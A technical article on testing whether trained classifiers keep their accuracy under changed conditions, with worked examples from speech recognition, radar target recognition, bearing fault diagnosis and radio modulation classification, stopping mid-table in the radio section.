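# Testing whether a trained classifier keeps its accuracy when conditions change

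## What a condition sweep measures

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort vibration recordings by kind of fault, radio signals by kind of transmission, chest X-rays by diagnosis, or typed messages by whether they are malicious. Engineers rarely write the sorting rule themselves. They collect examples with the right answers attached (labelled data) and run a procedure, called training, that adjusts the program until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The adjusted program is called a trained model.

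A condition is a setting under which people gather data, such as a noise level, the load on a motor, a hospital, a make of sensor or a month. In use, a classifier will often receive data from conditions that were not in its training data, and its accuracy may fall. A common check is the condition sweep, a test that reports accuracy separately at each of several conditions. The set of conditions tested is called the grid. For example, a radio classifier might score 96% in weak noise, 95% in moderate noise and 94% in strong noise. To conclude that noise hardly affects it, we would also need to know which noise levels the training data contained (the training range).

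### Accuracy, AUC and the operating point

Developers estimate accuracy on test data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. Developers usually get test data by splitting one collection at random, say 70% for training and 30% for testing. Both parts then come from the same conditions, so a high score is evidence that the model works on new samples from those conditions. Even that evidence is weaker if there is leakage, which is information that the training and test data share but that will be missing when the model is in use. For example, if an engineer cuts one long recording into overlapping pieces and puts some in each set, parts of the test data will also be in the training data.

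Accuracy also counts two kinds of mistake together. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001) separates them for software that picks out military vehicles in sensor images. The probability of detection is the fraction of the targets present that the software finds. The probability of a false alarm is the number of times the software declares a target where there is none, divided by the number of objects it could have confused with a target.

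Most classifiers compute a score and label the input positive when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more positive cases but also raises more false alarms. The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the two error rates that result. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

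AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a new sensor adds 0.2 to every score. The order stays the same, so a sweep that reports only AUC would show no change. But if the threshold is still 0.5, every negative case that used to score between 0.3 and 0.5 would now set off a false alarm.

### Three ways for data to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a classifier was trained on and that of the data it is used on. We write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label. There are three main kinds of shift.

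The distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, can change while the distribution of correct labels for any given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a wildlife classifier trained on daytime pictures may start to receive pictures taken at dusk, in which the correct label for a deer is still "deer".

The class frequencies $p(y)$ can change while the inputs within each class are distributed as before. For example, suppose a medical test flags 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, its accuracy is 92.5%, and about 95% of the people it flags are sick. If the test is then used, with the same error rates, to screen 10,000 people of whom 100 are sick, it flags 90 of the sick and 495 of the healthy. Its accuracy rises to almost 95%, but only 15% of the people it flags are sick.

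The relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, can also change. For example, a text message saying that a parcel is waiting at the depot used to come from couriers. Fraudsters then copied the wording, so the same message is now usually a fraud. A filter trained on the old messages still classifies it as legitimate.

A sweep over noise levels that keeps the same classes in the same proportions tests only the effect of changed inputs. Moving a classifier to another hospital can change the inputs, the class proportions and the labeling criteria at once, because the new hospital may have a different scanner, a different share of sick patients, and doctors who use a different threshold for calling a patient sick.

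Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, cut the matter differently, in a way that fits condition sweeps well. They describe each image by a list of attributes. One is the label; the others, such as the hospital or the colour of an object, are a nuisance. They assume that images with given attributes arise in the same way everywhere, so that a shift is a change in how often the attribute values occur, alone or together. If most ellipses in the training data are blue and most hearts are red, a model can name the shape by looking at the colour. Colour is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no tie to it elsewhere. A value may also be rare in training and common in testing. Or it may be absent from training altogether, which they call unseen data shift:

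$$p_{\text{train}}(a = v) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(a = v) > 0.$$

In this last case, they also require the training data to contain at least two values of the attribute. Otherwise the model cannot learn from the data that the attribute does not matter. If all the pictures come from a single hospital, for example, the training data contains no example of the same disease under two scanners.

### The train–test matrix

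A train–test matrix is a table of accuracies with training conditions as rows and test conditions as columns. It makes explicit what a single line of scores leaves out. Four common designs fill different parts of it:

- Separate training: a new model for each condition, tested at that condition.
- Pooled training: one model trained on all conditions together, then tested at each.
- Single-condition training: one model trained at one condition and tested at the others.
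- Leave-one-condition-out: a model trained on all conditions but one and tested at the one left out.

The figures below are invented. A is weak noise, B is moderate noise and C is strong noise. A dash marks an unmeasured cell.

| Training data | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 81% | 58% |
| B | – | 95% | – |
| C | – | – | 94% |
| A, B and C | 95% | 94% | 93% |
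| A and B | – | – | 66% |

Separate training yields the diagonal at the top (96, 95 and 94%). Each score comes from a different model, trained and tested at a single noise level. To get 94% in strong noise, a user must know that the noise is strong, have labelled data from strong noise, and install the model trained on them. The diagonal is good evidence that the method can learn the task at each noise level. It is no evidence about whether a trained model keeps its accuracy when the noise level changes, because the level never changed for any of the models.

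Pooled training yields 95, 94 and 93%. This is more convenient because one model now serves all three noise levels, though its accuracy is one point lower at each. But the model was trained on every condition it was tested on, so these are fixed-setting accuracies, like those on the diagonal. The model may have learned features that persist through noise of any strength, or it may have learned three rules that each work at one noise level. The scores at A, B and C would be the same either way, and the difference would show only in a test at a fourth level, D.

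If A, B and C are the only conditions that will ever occur, the pooled scores are what the user needs, and robustness to D does not matter. Some factories, for example, run a machine at only three loads. Relying on the pooled scores is a mistake only for conditions outside the training range.

The scores of the model trained only at A are evidence about robustness, because they come from testing one model in all three conditions. It scores 96% at A, 81% at B and 58% at C, a loss of 38 points from A to C. Some of that loss might occur because strong noise makes the task harder for any model. The diagonal helps estimate how much, since a model trained at C scores 94% there. So about 2 of the 38 points reflect the difficulty of C, and the other 36 come from not having trained there.

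The model trained on A and B scores 66% at C, which here is a held-out condition, used only for testing and not for training or model selection. Adding B recovered 8 of the 36 points, assuming the two training sets were the same size. If they weren't, some of the gain may come from having more data. The model is still 28 points short of what training at C can achieve. Someone with only the pooled row would have estimated the accuracy in strong noise at 93%.

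In a full leave-one-condition-out test, the tester sets aside each condition in turn, trains the model and chooses all its settings on the rest, and then measures accuracy once on the condition set aside. The example needs two more models, one trained on A and C and tested at B, the other trained on B and C and tested at A. The separate scores matter more than their mean, because the mean can be 85% even when one score is 66%.

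Leave-one-condition-out testing can mislead in two ways. The more common mistake is to train fifty variants on conditions A and B, then report the best score on C. That score is too high because C, though held out of training, was used to choose the winner. The second problem is that most developers would sensibly go on to train a final model on A, B and C together and deploy it, which leaves no held-out condition to test it on. The earlier scores describe the training procedure, and they are evidence about the final model only to the extent that adding one more condition to training makes little difference. Three scores are also a small sample of conditions, so a forecast for an untested condition must allow for the spread between conditions as well as the number of samples within each.

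A model that scores high at C may not be especially robust to change, because better models tend to score higher under all conditions. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

### "Keeps its accuracy" needs a margin

Suppose a model scores 95% at a training condition and 92% at a held-out one, with 200 independent samples in each test. Has it kept its accuracy? A common procedure is to test the difference for statistical significance, find none, and answer yes. The 95% interval for the loss is

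$$0.95 - 0.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{200}} \approx 0.030 \pm 0.048,$$

which runs from a gain of about 1.8 points to a loss of about 7.8 points. Zero lies inside, so the difference is indeed not significant. A loss of 5 points lies inside too. The data are compatible with no loss at all and with a loss that would more than double the error rate.

The significance test starts from the assumption that accuracy has not dropped and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it. Small tests produce little evidence, so they tend to leave the assumption in place even when accuracy has dropped. With 40 samples per condition, a fall from 95% to 85% would not be significant. Testing fewer samples therefore makes it easier to report that a classifier is robust.

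"Keeps its accuracy" is a non-inferiority claim, the kind medical statisticians test when they want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one. The tester first fixes a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that will still count as keeping accuracy. The claim holds if the whole interval for the loss lies below the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the example fails because its interval extends to 7.8. This leaves open whether the model has lost as much as 5 points. If the observed scores stayed at 95% and 92%, the tester would need about 1,160 samples per condition to bring the upper end of the interval down to 5.

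The margin has to be set before anyone sees the data, because someone who has already seen the 7.8-point loss can decide that 8 points are tolerable. It should depend on how the classifier will be used. A loss of 5 points may be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in one that reads mammograms.

This calculation depends heavily on the observations being independent. The independent unit is the physical or social source of many samples, such as one bearing, one patient or one hospital. For predicting how the classifier will do on a fifth machine, two hundred recordings from four machines are closer to four observations than to two hundred, so the true interval is much wider than the formula gives.

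### Aurora-2: seen and unseen noises

About 25 years ago, speech researchers built a standard test that separates conditions seen in training from unseen ones. *The AURORA experimental framework for the performance evaluations of speech recognition systems* (Hirsch and Pearce, 2000) presented the test, which became known as Aurora-2. Systems must recognise strings of spoken English digits with artificially added noise. The unseen conditions seem to have been added in the second version. ISLRN's *AURORA Project Database 2.0* (2014), an entry in a registry of language resources, lists that version's additions as a training set of clean speech, a test set whose noises do not match those in training, and a test with a distorted channel, as a different telephone line might produce. NII's *IPSJ SIG-SLP Speech Recognition Evaluation Environment* describes a Japanese version with the same structure.

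Aurora-2 contains several of the designs. Training on clean speech and testing in noise is single-condition training. Training on many noises is pooled training if the test uses the same noises, and it holds conditions out if the test uses different ones.

Droppo and Acero (2005), in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*, used the multi-condition version. Its 8,440 training utterances contain all the noise types of test set A, at some of the noise levels. Set B has other noise types, which come from different sources but have long-term spectra similar to those of the training noises. Shift strength, the distance of a test condition from the training range along some scale, was therefore small on the scale that probably matters most. Their baseline recogniser got 7.16% of the words wrong on set A and 7.38% on set B. This is good evidence that accuracy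 holds for new sources of familiar-sounding noise, but not that it holds for noise with a very different spectrum, such as a siren.

In their main experiment, Droppo and Acero added a stage that transforms the sound features before recognition, and trained it in repeated passes over the training data. On set A, the largest version cut the error rate from 7.16% to 6.37% after three passes, and versions of every size stayed better than the baseline for several more passes. On set B, the best result was 7.21%, after a single pass, and after four passes most versions were worse than the baseline. So for part of the training, most versions were better than the baseline on the seen noises of set A but worse on the unseen noises of set B. A tester with only set A would have reported progress, and one who looked only at the average over all test sets might have done the same, because, as Droppo and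 Acero write, "large gains in anticipated noises can swamp small losses in unanticipated noises".

### Radar: standard and extended operating conditions

Radar researchers made a similar distinction a few years earlier. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite, and automatic target recognition is the task of identifying vehicles in such images. In the 1990s the US programme MSTAR (moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition) aimed to develop recognisers that would work in the field. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explained that a recogniser that compares new images with stored measurements is limited to the situations those measurements cover. They used the term "extended operating conditions" for the changes a recogniser should withstand, including changes in the angle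 of view, turned turrets and other moving parts, partial concealment, and differences between vehicles of the same type.

Evaluators of such systems were already uneasy about what a test score meant. In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) split performance into accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility so that testers would consider how their test data related to their training data. In the same period, Zelnio, Garber and colleagues wrote that the field had solved target recognition only where the training conditions fully represent the test conditions.

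The standard operating conditions are close to that solved case. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes the usual setup, in which the training and test images show the same individual vehicles, identified by serial number, from ten vehicle types. The radar looks down at 17° below the horizontal for the training images and 15° for the test images. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still used this setup, with 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images of ten vehicles, one of each type.

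Strictly speaking, 15° is a held-out condition, and the two-degree change does make some difference. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) explains that speckle, the grain in radar images, changes markedly when the angle shifts by a few degrees, while the target's shape hardly changes. A recogniser that had only memorised the speckle would therefore fail. But the test covers one T-72 tank, and good accuracy on 196 images of it is weak evidence about other T-72s. The recogniser may also use the background as a shortcut. Most of the public MSTAR images come from one location, and *NUDT4MSTAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to a correlation between vehicle and background in them. Recent methods reach nearly 99% accuracy under the standard conditions.

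Under the extended conditions, testers typically train at 17° and test at 30° or 45°. However, the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) found more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one, too many for direct comparison between methods. A claim that a classifier is accurate under extended operating conditions is therefore definite only if it lists the conditions.

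With the MSTAR problems in mind, Liu and colleagues built a larger collection of 194,324 images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene at angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Their results give measured accuracies for two of the designs. ConvNeXt, a widely used image-classification network, scored 96.0% when they pooled all conditions and split the images at random. When trained only at 15°, it scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°.

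The comparison is flawed because the pooled model had 68,091 training images and the 15° model had 24,361. But when they trained ConvNeXt on 24,361 images from radar waves of one polarisation, it scored 83.1% on the other polarisations. A training set of this size is therefore enough to train a good classifier of these 40 types, so its size alone cannot explain a score of 21.3%. The pooled result also shows that a model can classify images from 60° well. The four angles are about equally common in the data, so roughly a quarter of the pooled test images should come from 60°. Even if all of the pooled model's errors had fallen on those images, its accuracy on them would have been about 84%. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the angles missing in training.

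### How far a robustness claim reaches

Calling a method robust means little unless you say what change it is robust to. Liu and colleagues compared ten methods on the same benchmark, and a different one did best under each of three changes, so the results don't give a general ranking by robustness. ConvNeXt did best under new depression angles, with an average accuracy of 43.1%. When they trained on vehicles facing one range of directions and tested on the others, ViT did best, with 29.0% to ConvNeXt's 21.1%. ViT is a different kind of network and had come last of the ten in the pooled test. When they trained on open ground and tested among buildings and trees, HDANet did best, with 33.6%, about twice ConvNeXt's 16.5%.

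The same is true outside radar. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods across several image collections and kinds of shift, and the best method depended on both the collection and the shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for systems that learn by trial and error. These systems are not classifiers, but they raise the same question of evidence. The paper concludes that "strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others".

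Even a sweep of many conditions measures accuracy only for the combinations it tests. Higdon criticised radar evaluators for changing one factor at a time. With three factors that are each present or absent, say camouflage, an earth wall around the vehicle and an unusual viewing angle, that method tests four of the eight possible combinations, the plain case and each factor alone. It never tests a vehicle that is both camouflaged and behind a wall, and the accuracy lost in that case may not equal the sum of the two separate losses.

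A robustness claim should therefore cover only the conditions tested, and it should name them, along with the training conditions and the margin. For the invented classifier, the claim would be that after training in weak and moderate noise, it scores 66% in strong noise, so it does not keep its accuracy there within a margin of 5 points. The test does not show how accurate the classifier is in still stronger noise or in a different kind of noise.

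## Bearing faults: the same parts tested under different motor loads

A rolling bearing holds a turning shaft in place. It has an inner ring, an outer ring, and balls or rollers running between them. If one of these parts has a pit or a crack, the bearing produces a small impact each time the damaged spot meets another part. The rate of these impacts is a fixed multiple of the shaft speed (Nagaswetha and Pathak, 2026, *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?*). An outer-ring fault in one common type of bearing produces about 3.05 impacts per turn, or 76 per second at 1,500 turns per minute and 46 per second at 900. A fault classifier takes a short piece of a vibration recording and outputs the kind of fault, if any.

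Most researchers test such classifiers on data from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. According to the university's *Bearing Data Center*, engineers there cut small faults into bearings with electric discharges, put the bearings back into a motor, and recorded the vibration at loads of 0 to 3 horsepower. Researchers mostly use the faults with diameters of 0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches. For each end of the motor, the data include one damaged bearing per combination of fault type and size, recorded for about ten seconds at each load. The university's *Normal Baseline Data* has only four recordings of healthy bearings, one per load.

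Suppose an engineer trains a classifier at 0, 1 and 2 horsepower and tests it at 3. The load is new and no recording is in both sets, but the inner-ring fault at 3 horsepower is the same pit in the same bearing as at 0 horsepower. Every bearing also has small peculiarities of manufacture and mounting that affect its vibration, so a model can learn to identify the bearing and assign the label that goes with it, much as a filter for malicious prompts can learn which dataset a prompt came from. Changing the load does little to prevent this, because it slows the motor by less than 4%, from 1,797 to 1,730 turns per minute.

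In one popular version of the task, naming the fault is the same as naming the bearing, because each fault class comes from a single bearing. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) follows this version, which it calls the common protocol, with one healthy class and nine fault classes (three fault types, each in three sizes). The MSTAR radar test had a similar weakness, since one T-72 represented all T-72s.

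Several groups have compared splitting the data by load with splitting it so that no damaged bearing appears in both the training and test data. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) reports one such comparison, by Hendriks, Dumond and Knox, in which accuracy fell from 95% to 53%. However, the new split also reduced the number of damaged bearings in the training data from 18 to 6, so part of the drop may come from training on fewer bearings rather than from testing on new ones.

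### Keeping the model and changing the test set

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, removed this ambiguity by training a model once and testing it on different test sets. Any difference in score must come from the test data.

They sorted the Case Western recordings of faults at one end of the motor into 12 groups, one for each combination of four loads and three fault sizes. Each group has three recordings, one each of an inner-ring, an outer-ring and a ball fault. For each group, they trained a neural network on its recordings, then tested it on the same three bearings at the other three loads and on the bearings with the other two fault sizes. They left out the healthy recordings because they could not have kept them separate across the groups.

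In the Case Western data, a change of bearing also means a change of fault size. The data from Paderborn University in Germany are better suited to testing on new bearings because they include several bearings for each kind of fault. Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* lists 26 damaged and 6 healthy bearing states, with 20 four-second recordings for each setting. The four operating conditions differ in speed, torque and the force on the bearing. Vieira and colleagues used the 6 healthy bearings and 11 that had developed inner-ring or outer-ring faults in accelerated wear tests. They trained under three operating conditions, then tested on the same bearings under the fourth condition and on other bearings.

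The scores below are macro AUCs. The network has a separate yes-or-no output for each fault type, and the macro AUC is the average of these outputs' AUCs, so guessing gives 50%. The network received the raw signal over time, its spectrum (the strength of the vibration at each frequency), or its envelope spectrum, which makes it easier to see how often the impacts repeat.

| Data | Input | Same bearings, other conditions | Other bearings |
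|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | Raw signal | 100.00% | 63.17% |
| Case Western | Spectrum | 99.96% | 64.34% |
| Case Western | Envelope spectrum | 99.79% | 63.89% |
| Paderborn | Raw signal | 86.88% | 54.25% |
| Paderborn | Spectrum | 92.27% | 61.25% |
| Paderborn | Envelope spectrum | 87.79% | 76.98% |

The Case Western network, trained on the raw signal from one recording per fault type, ranked every recording correctly at loads absent from its training data. It also scored 100.00% on unused parts of its training recordings, so the change of load caused no measurable drop in its score. On other bearings, it scored 63.17%.

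The Paderborn conditions differ more, and changing them did lower accuracy. With the raw signal, the network scored 98.57% on further recordings of the same bearings under the same conditions. Accuracy was about 12 points lower under a new condition and about 44 points lower on new bearings, which is almost the level of guessing. Splitting the data by condition therefore measures a real loss of accuracy, but a much smaller one than a user would see after replacing a bearing.

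It could also lead an engineer to choose the wrong input. The spectrum scored highest under the new condition, at 92.27%, but on new bearings the envelope spectrum scored almost 16 points higher than the spectrum. The differences under the new condition are small compared with the spread between splits, so another set of splits might have produced a different order. Still, they did not show the envelope spectrum's large advantage on new bearings.

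Vieira and colleagues also report very small p-values for these gaps, but the p-values overstate the evidence because the tests treat 20 splits of the same 17 Paderborn bearings as independent. The 33-point gap with the raw signal is still hard to attribute to chance.

To see what a network had learned, they examined the internal features of one trained on the 0.007-inch faults at a single load. The features with the most weight in its decisions had similar values for the same bearing at all four loads, but inconsistent values for inner-ring and outer-ring faults of the next size. This would be expected if the network had learned to recognise individual bearings, although features specific to one fault size would produce a similar pattern.

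The effect was much smaller on data from the University of Ottawa, where the raw-signal score was 87.25% on new bearings and 90.23% in the leaky test. There are two likely reasons. First, only the severe-fault recordings in the leaky test came from training bearings, and these made up at most a third of the test set. Second, the Ottawa engineers recorded every bearing while it was healthy, then with a weak fault and then with a severe one, so recognising a bearing is not enough to tell whether it is faulty. In the Case Western and Paderborn data, each damaged bearing has only one label, so recognising the bearing is enough to classify it correctly.

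### A synthetic example with a known ceiling

Nobody knows how well the best possible classifier would do on real bearings, so Vieira and colleagues also built an artificial example in which they could calculate this. It has 48 bearings, half healthy and half faulty, with 40 samples from each bearing. Each sample has 51 numbers. Three of them carry information about the fault, averaging 0 in healthy bearings and 1.5 in faulty ones. The other 48 are identity features, one for each bearing, and each is high, at about 8, only in samples from its own bearing. All 51 numbers include random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

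For a bearing that was not in the training data, the identity features are useless. The best rule is to average the three fault features and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. The average of three such numbers has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, so the threshold lies $0.75\sqrt{3} \approx 1.30$ standard deviations from the centre of either class. The best possible accuracy is therefore

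$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \approx 90.30\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

Vieira and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a decision tree. Logistic regression multiplies each of the 51 numbers by a weight and adds the results, so it can store a separate weight for every bearing. The decision tree could apply at most three yes-or-no tests in a row, each on one number, which left little room to memorise bearings.

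On new samples from the training bearings, logistic regression did better than the tree and exceeded 90.30%, which it could do only by using the identity features. On new bearings, the tree did better whenever there were four or more training bearings, so a researcher who had only the leaky test would have chosen the worse model.

The example shows that leakage can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens with real data, because its designers chose how strong the identity features would be. The score above the 90.30% ceiling is a correct estimate for someone who will only ever use the classifier on those same bearings, but the ceiling applies to anyone who will use it on others.

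### More bearings or more recordings

In the synthetic example, both classifiers became more accurate on new bearings as the number of training bearings grew, and the gap between their scores on the leaky and valid tests narrowed. A model trained on one healthy and one faulty bearing can tell them apart by any peculiarity of either one. With twenty of each, memorising individual bearings is harder, and the features that all the faulty bearings share become more useful.

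Vieira and colleagues checked this on real data by training on one, two, three or four of the five Ottawa bearings available for each fault type and testing on the rest. More bearings bring more recordings, so they adjusted the length of training to keep the total number of samples the same. For instance, they used 36 recordings 600 times each and 24 recordings 900 times each, for a total of 21,600 in both cases. The average score on new bearings still rose with the number of training bearings. They found the same trend in the Paderborn data, in the Case Western data (where only two splits were possible) and in a fourth collection, from Hanoi.

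This rules out longer training as the explanation, but it does not fully separate the variety of bearings from the amount of data, because 24 recordings shown 900 times provide less information than 36 recordings shown 600 times. A test that isolates variety could, for example, compare ten recordings from each of two bearings with two recordings from each of ten bearings.

Mallick and Choi (2026), in *When Labels Are Scarce*, ran an experiment of that kind on gearboxes. Their recordings differed in speed and torque, but they did not vary the number of physical gearboxes. They gave each model 12 half-second pieces per class, from one, three or six recordings. Both models did best with three, which suggests some variety is better than none when data are scarce, but not that more is always better. They trained each model only once per setting, so the peak at three may be partly luck.

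The Paderborn data provide some further evidence that many recordings of a few bearings are a poor substitute for variety. In their main evaluation, with tuned settings, Vieira and colleagues trained on 880 Paderborn recordings and reached 79.56% on new bearings with the best input. With only 36 Ottawa recordings, they reached 93.12%. The training sets had nearly the same number of bearings, 11 from Paderborn and 12 from Ottawa, but each Ottawa bearing was recorded in three states of health. The faults and test stands also differ, so the three states may not fully explain the gap in results.

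The test data have the same limitation. The Ottawa test sets contained up to 240 one-second pieces, but these came from 24 recordings of eight bearings, so there were only eight independent units. Pieces of the same recording got very similar scores, which caused visible steps in the ROC curves.

### How researchers split their data

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested a classifier on the same collection of bearing data. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by condition (usually load, but sometimes speed or noise level), and one did not state its method. None described a split by bearing. Five papers reported 100% accuracy, twelve reported at least 97%, and the one with no stated method reported over 94%.

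The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, all from one journal. But earlier reviews cited by Vieira and colleagues found much the same. One concluded that 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data were open to this kind of bias. Another found only six rigorous splits in 55 papers from 2020 to 2024.

The reported scores don't estimate accuracy on a new bearing, though they may be accurate for the splits used. Most also leave little room for comparing methods, since a better method can hardly improve on 99.9%. Mallick and Choi also split the Case Western data by operating condition, but they describe the split correctly, writing that their test covers "operating-condition changes, not independent bearing populations".

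### When the same bearing stays in service

Vieira and colleagues argue for splitting by bearing because they consider a factory that replaces its bearings during maintenance. They recommend matching the split to the use. For example, if a classifier will run on unseen machines, the tester should hold out whole machines. By the same reasoning, a split by load is legitimate if the bearing will stay the same and only the load will change. A plant might keep running a bearing it knows is damaged until the next shutdown, and want a monitor that still recognises the fault when the load changes.

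But that use is narrow, because most buyers of a fault classifier want to detect damage that has not happened yet. They can record their own bearing while it is healthy, but their examples of damage must come from other bearings. If we put the same damaged bearing in both the training and test sets, we assume that buyers already have recordings of the fault they want to detect.

A change of load can be hard even for a model trained on the same machine. Silva (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Generalize Across Load?*, tested classifiers that use a motor's electric current to count the broken bars in its rotor. All the data came from one motor on one test bench. When the training data included every load, nearly all methods classified every test recording correctly. When Silva trained on loads of 2.5 newton-metres and above and tested at 0.5 and 1.0, accuracy was between 22% and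 40%, where guessing would give 20%. Physics explains much of the drop. A broken bar adds a weak extra frequency to the current, and the difference in its strength between a healthy rotor and one with four broken bars was about 17 decibels at the heaviest load and 2.4 at the lightest.

Changes in speed can reduce accuracy just as much. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) used bearing data from Jiangnan University in China and held out each shaft speed in turn. Accuracy at an unseen speed could fall below that of always guessing the most common class. Researchers usually report results for a single held-out speed, which was the easiest one in this test.

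A model tested on a split by condition can score well by recognising the machine, so a high score is weak evidence that it keeps its accuracy when conditions change. A low score is still strong evidence of a problem, because the model failed even with that advantage.

### New bearings with new fault sizes

On the Case Western data, accuracy fell from 100.00% to 63.17% when both the bearing and the fault size changed. No analysis can separate the two effects, because there is only one bearing of each kind. Rosa and colleagues add that training on a single fault size is unrealistic, since real faults come in many sizes.

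Nagaswetha and Pathak trained on two of the three fault sizes at the lightest load, then tested on the third size at the other loads. With the 0.007-inch faults held out, one of their networks scored 100%, so a model can sometimes work on a new bearing and a new fault size at once. With the 0.014-inch faults held out, no model recognised the outer-ring fault, even when trained on labelled data from the test load, so the change of load was not the cause. They cite an earlier study of the Case Western data that found several of the 0.014-inch recordings difficult or impossible to diagnose by conventional analysis.

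Hard recordings and unfamiliar fault sizes therefore probably explain some of the loss on other bearings. But the difficulty of the recordings also makes the perfect score on the same bearings more suspicious. Vieira and colleagues' network also ranked the 0.014-inch recordings perfectly after training on those bearings at another load. It may have found real signs of damage that conventional analysis misses, but the simpler explanation is that it recognised the bearings.

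The 63.17% figure is also not an estimate of the best possible result on these data, because Vieira and colleagues deliberately left that network untuned and trained it on three bearings. In their main evaluation, they trained on 12 damaged bearings of mixed sizes, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) reached 85.06% on new bearings. But when set to detect 90% of the faults, the forest still had high false-alarm rates of 27% for inner-ring faults, 35% for ball faults and 42% for outer-ring faults.

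### High scores on new Paderborn bearings

The Paderborn data avoid the fixed link between bearing and fault size, but researchers disagree about how hard they are to classify. Vieira and colleagues list three studies that apparently kept training and test bearings strictly apart and still reported strong results, in one case an accuracy of 98.3%, but they could not reproduce these results. Their own best score was 79.56%, with a standard deviation of 13 points across splits, so a favourable choice of test bearings could produce a score well above the average.

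Nagaswetha and Pathak also got high scores on new Paderborn bearings. They used nine bearings, three for each of three classes, and held out one per class at a time. They trained at 1,500 turns per minute. On held-out bearings, a network that works on the frequencies in the signal was 95% accurate when the torque changed and 93% accurate when the force changed. A more conventional network scored 81% and 78%. These results show that a classifier can stay accurate on new bearings. They do not directly contradict Vieira and colleagues, because four of the six damaged bearings had artificial damage, which that study excluded, and because accuracy and AUC are different measures.

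The same experiment shows that testing on held-out bearings is not enough to tell whether a classifier will work under new conditions. When Nagaswetha and Pathak lowered the shaft speed from 1,500 to 900 turns per minute, their better network's accuracy on held-out bearings fell to 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Unlike a change in torque or force, a change in speed alters the rate of the impacts. Resampling the signal so that each turn of the shaft had the same length raised the accuracy to 61%. A network trained at 900 turns per minute scored 97% on held-out bearings at that speed, so a test that held out bearings but kept the speed the same would not have revealed the problem.

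## Radio signals: accuracy at every noise level, failure at a new carrier frequency

A radio transmitter sends digital data by changing a steady wave, the carrier, in short steps called symbols. The modulation scheme is the rule that turns bits into symbols. In BPSK (binary phase-shift keying), each symbol gives the wave one of two phases, half a turn apart. QPSK uses four phases and 16PSK uses sixteen. The QAM schemes change the strength of the wave as well as its phase, and 256QAM has 256 different symbols. A receiver that monitors a frequency band often has no advance information about which scheme a signal uses and has to identify it from the signal. This task is modulation classification.

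The receiver measures the wave at regular intervals. Each measurement, or sample, consists of two numbers, I and Q, which together give the strength and phase of the wave. Snoap (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals*, writes the received signal as

$$x(t) = a\,s(t)\,e^{i(2\pi f_0 t + \phi)} + w(t),$$

where $s(t)$ is the transmitted signal, $a$ is its amplitude, $\phi$ is a starting phase and $w(t)$ is noise.

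Signals with the same scheme can still differ in several ways:

- The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers give it in decibels, as $10\log_{10}(P_{\text{signal}}/P_{\text{noise}})$. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, at 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and at −10 dB it is a tenth as strong.
- The symbol rate is the number of symbols per second. In a recording, it determines how many samples each symbol lasts.
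- The carrier frequency offset, $f_0$, is the part of the carrier frequency that the receiver fails to remove. The receiver subtracts the frequency it expects, but its oscillator never matches the transmitter's exactly. The remainder makes the phase of the whole recording rotate. With an offset of 0.01 turns per sample, it makes a full turn every 100 samples.

### Accuracy plotted against SNR

The standard figure in this field is a graph of accuracy against SNR, which is a condition sweep over noise levels. For example, Tokluoglu and Keresteci (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Using GRU Networks*, trained a network to distinguish BPSK, QPSK and 16PSK, and reported these accuracies:

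| SNR | BPSK | 16PSK | All three schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 68.5% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
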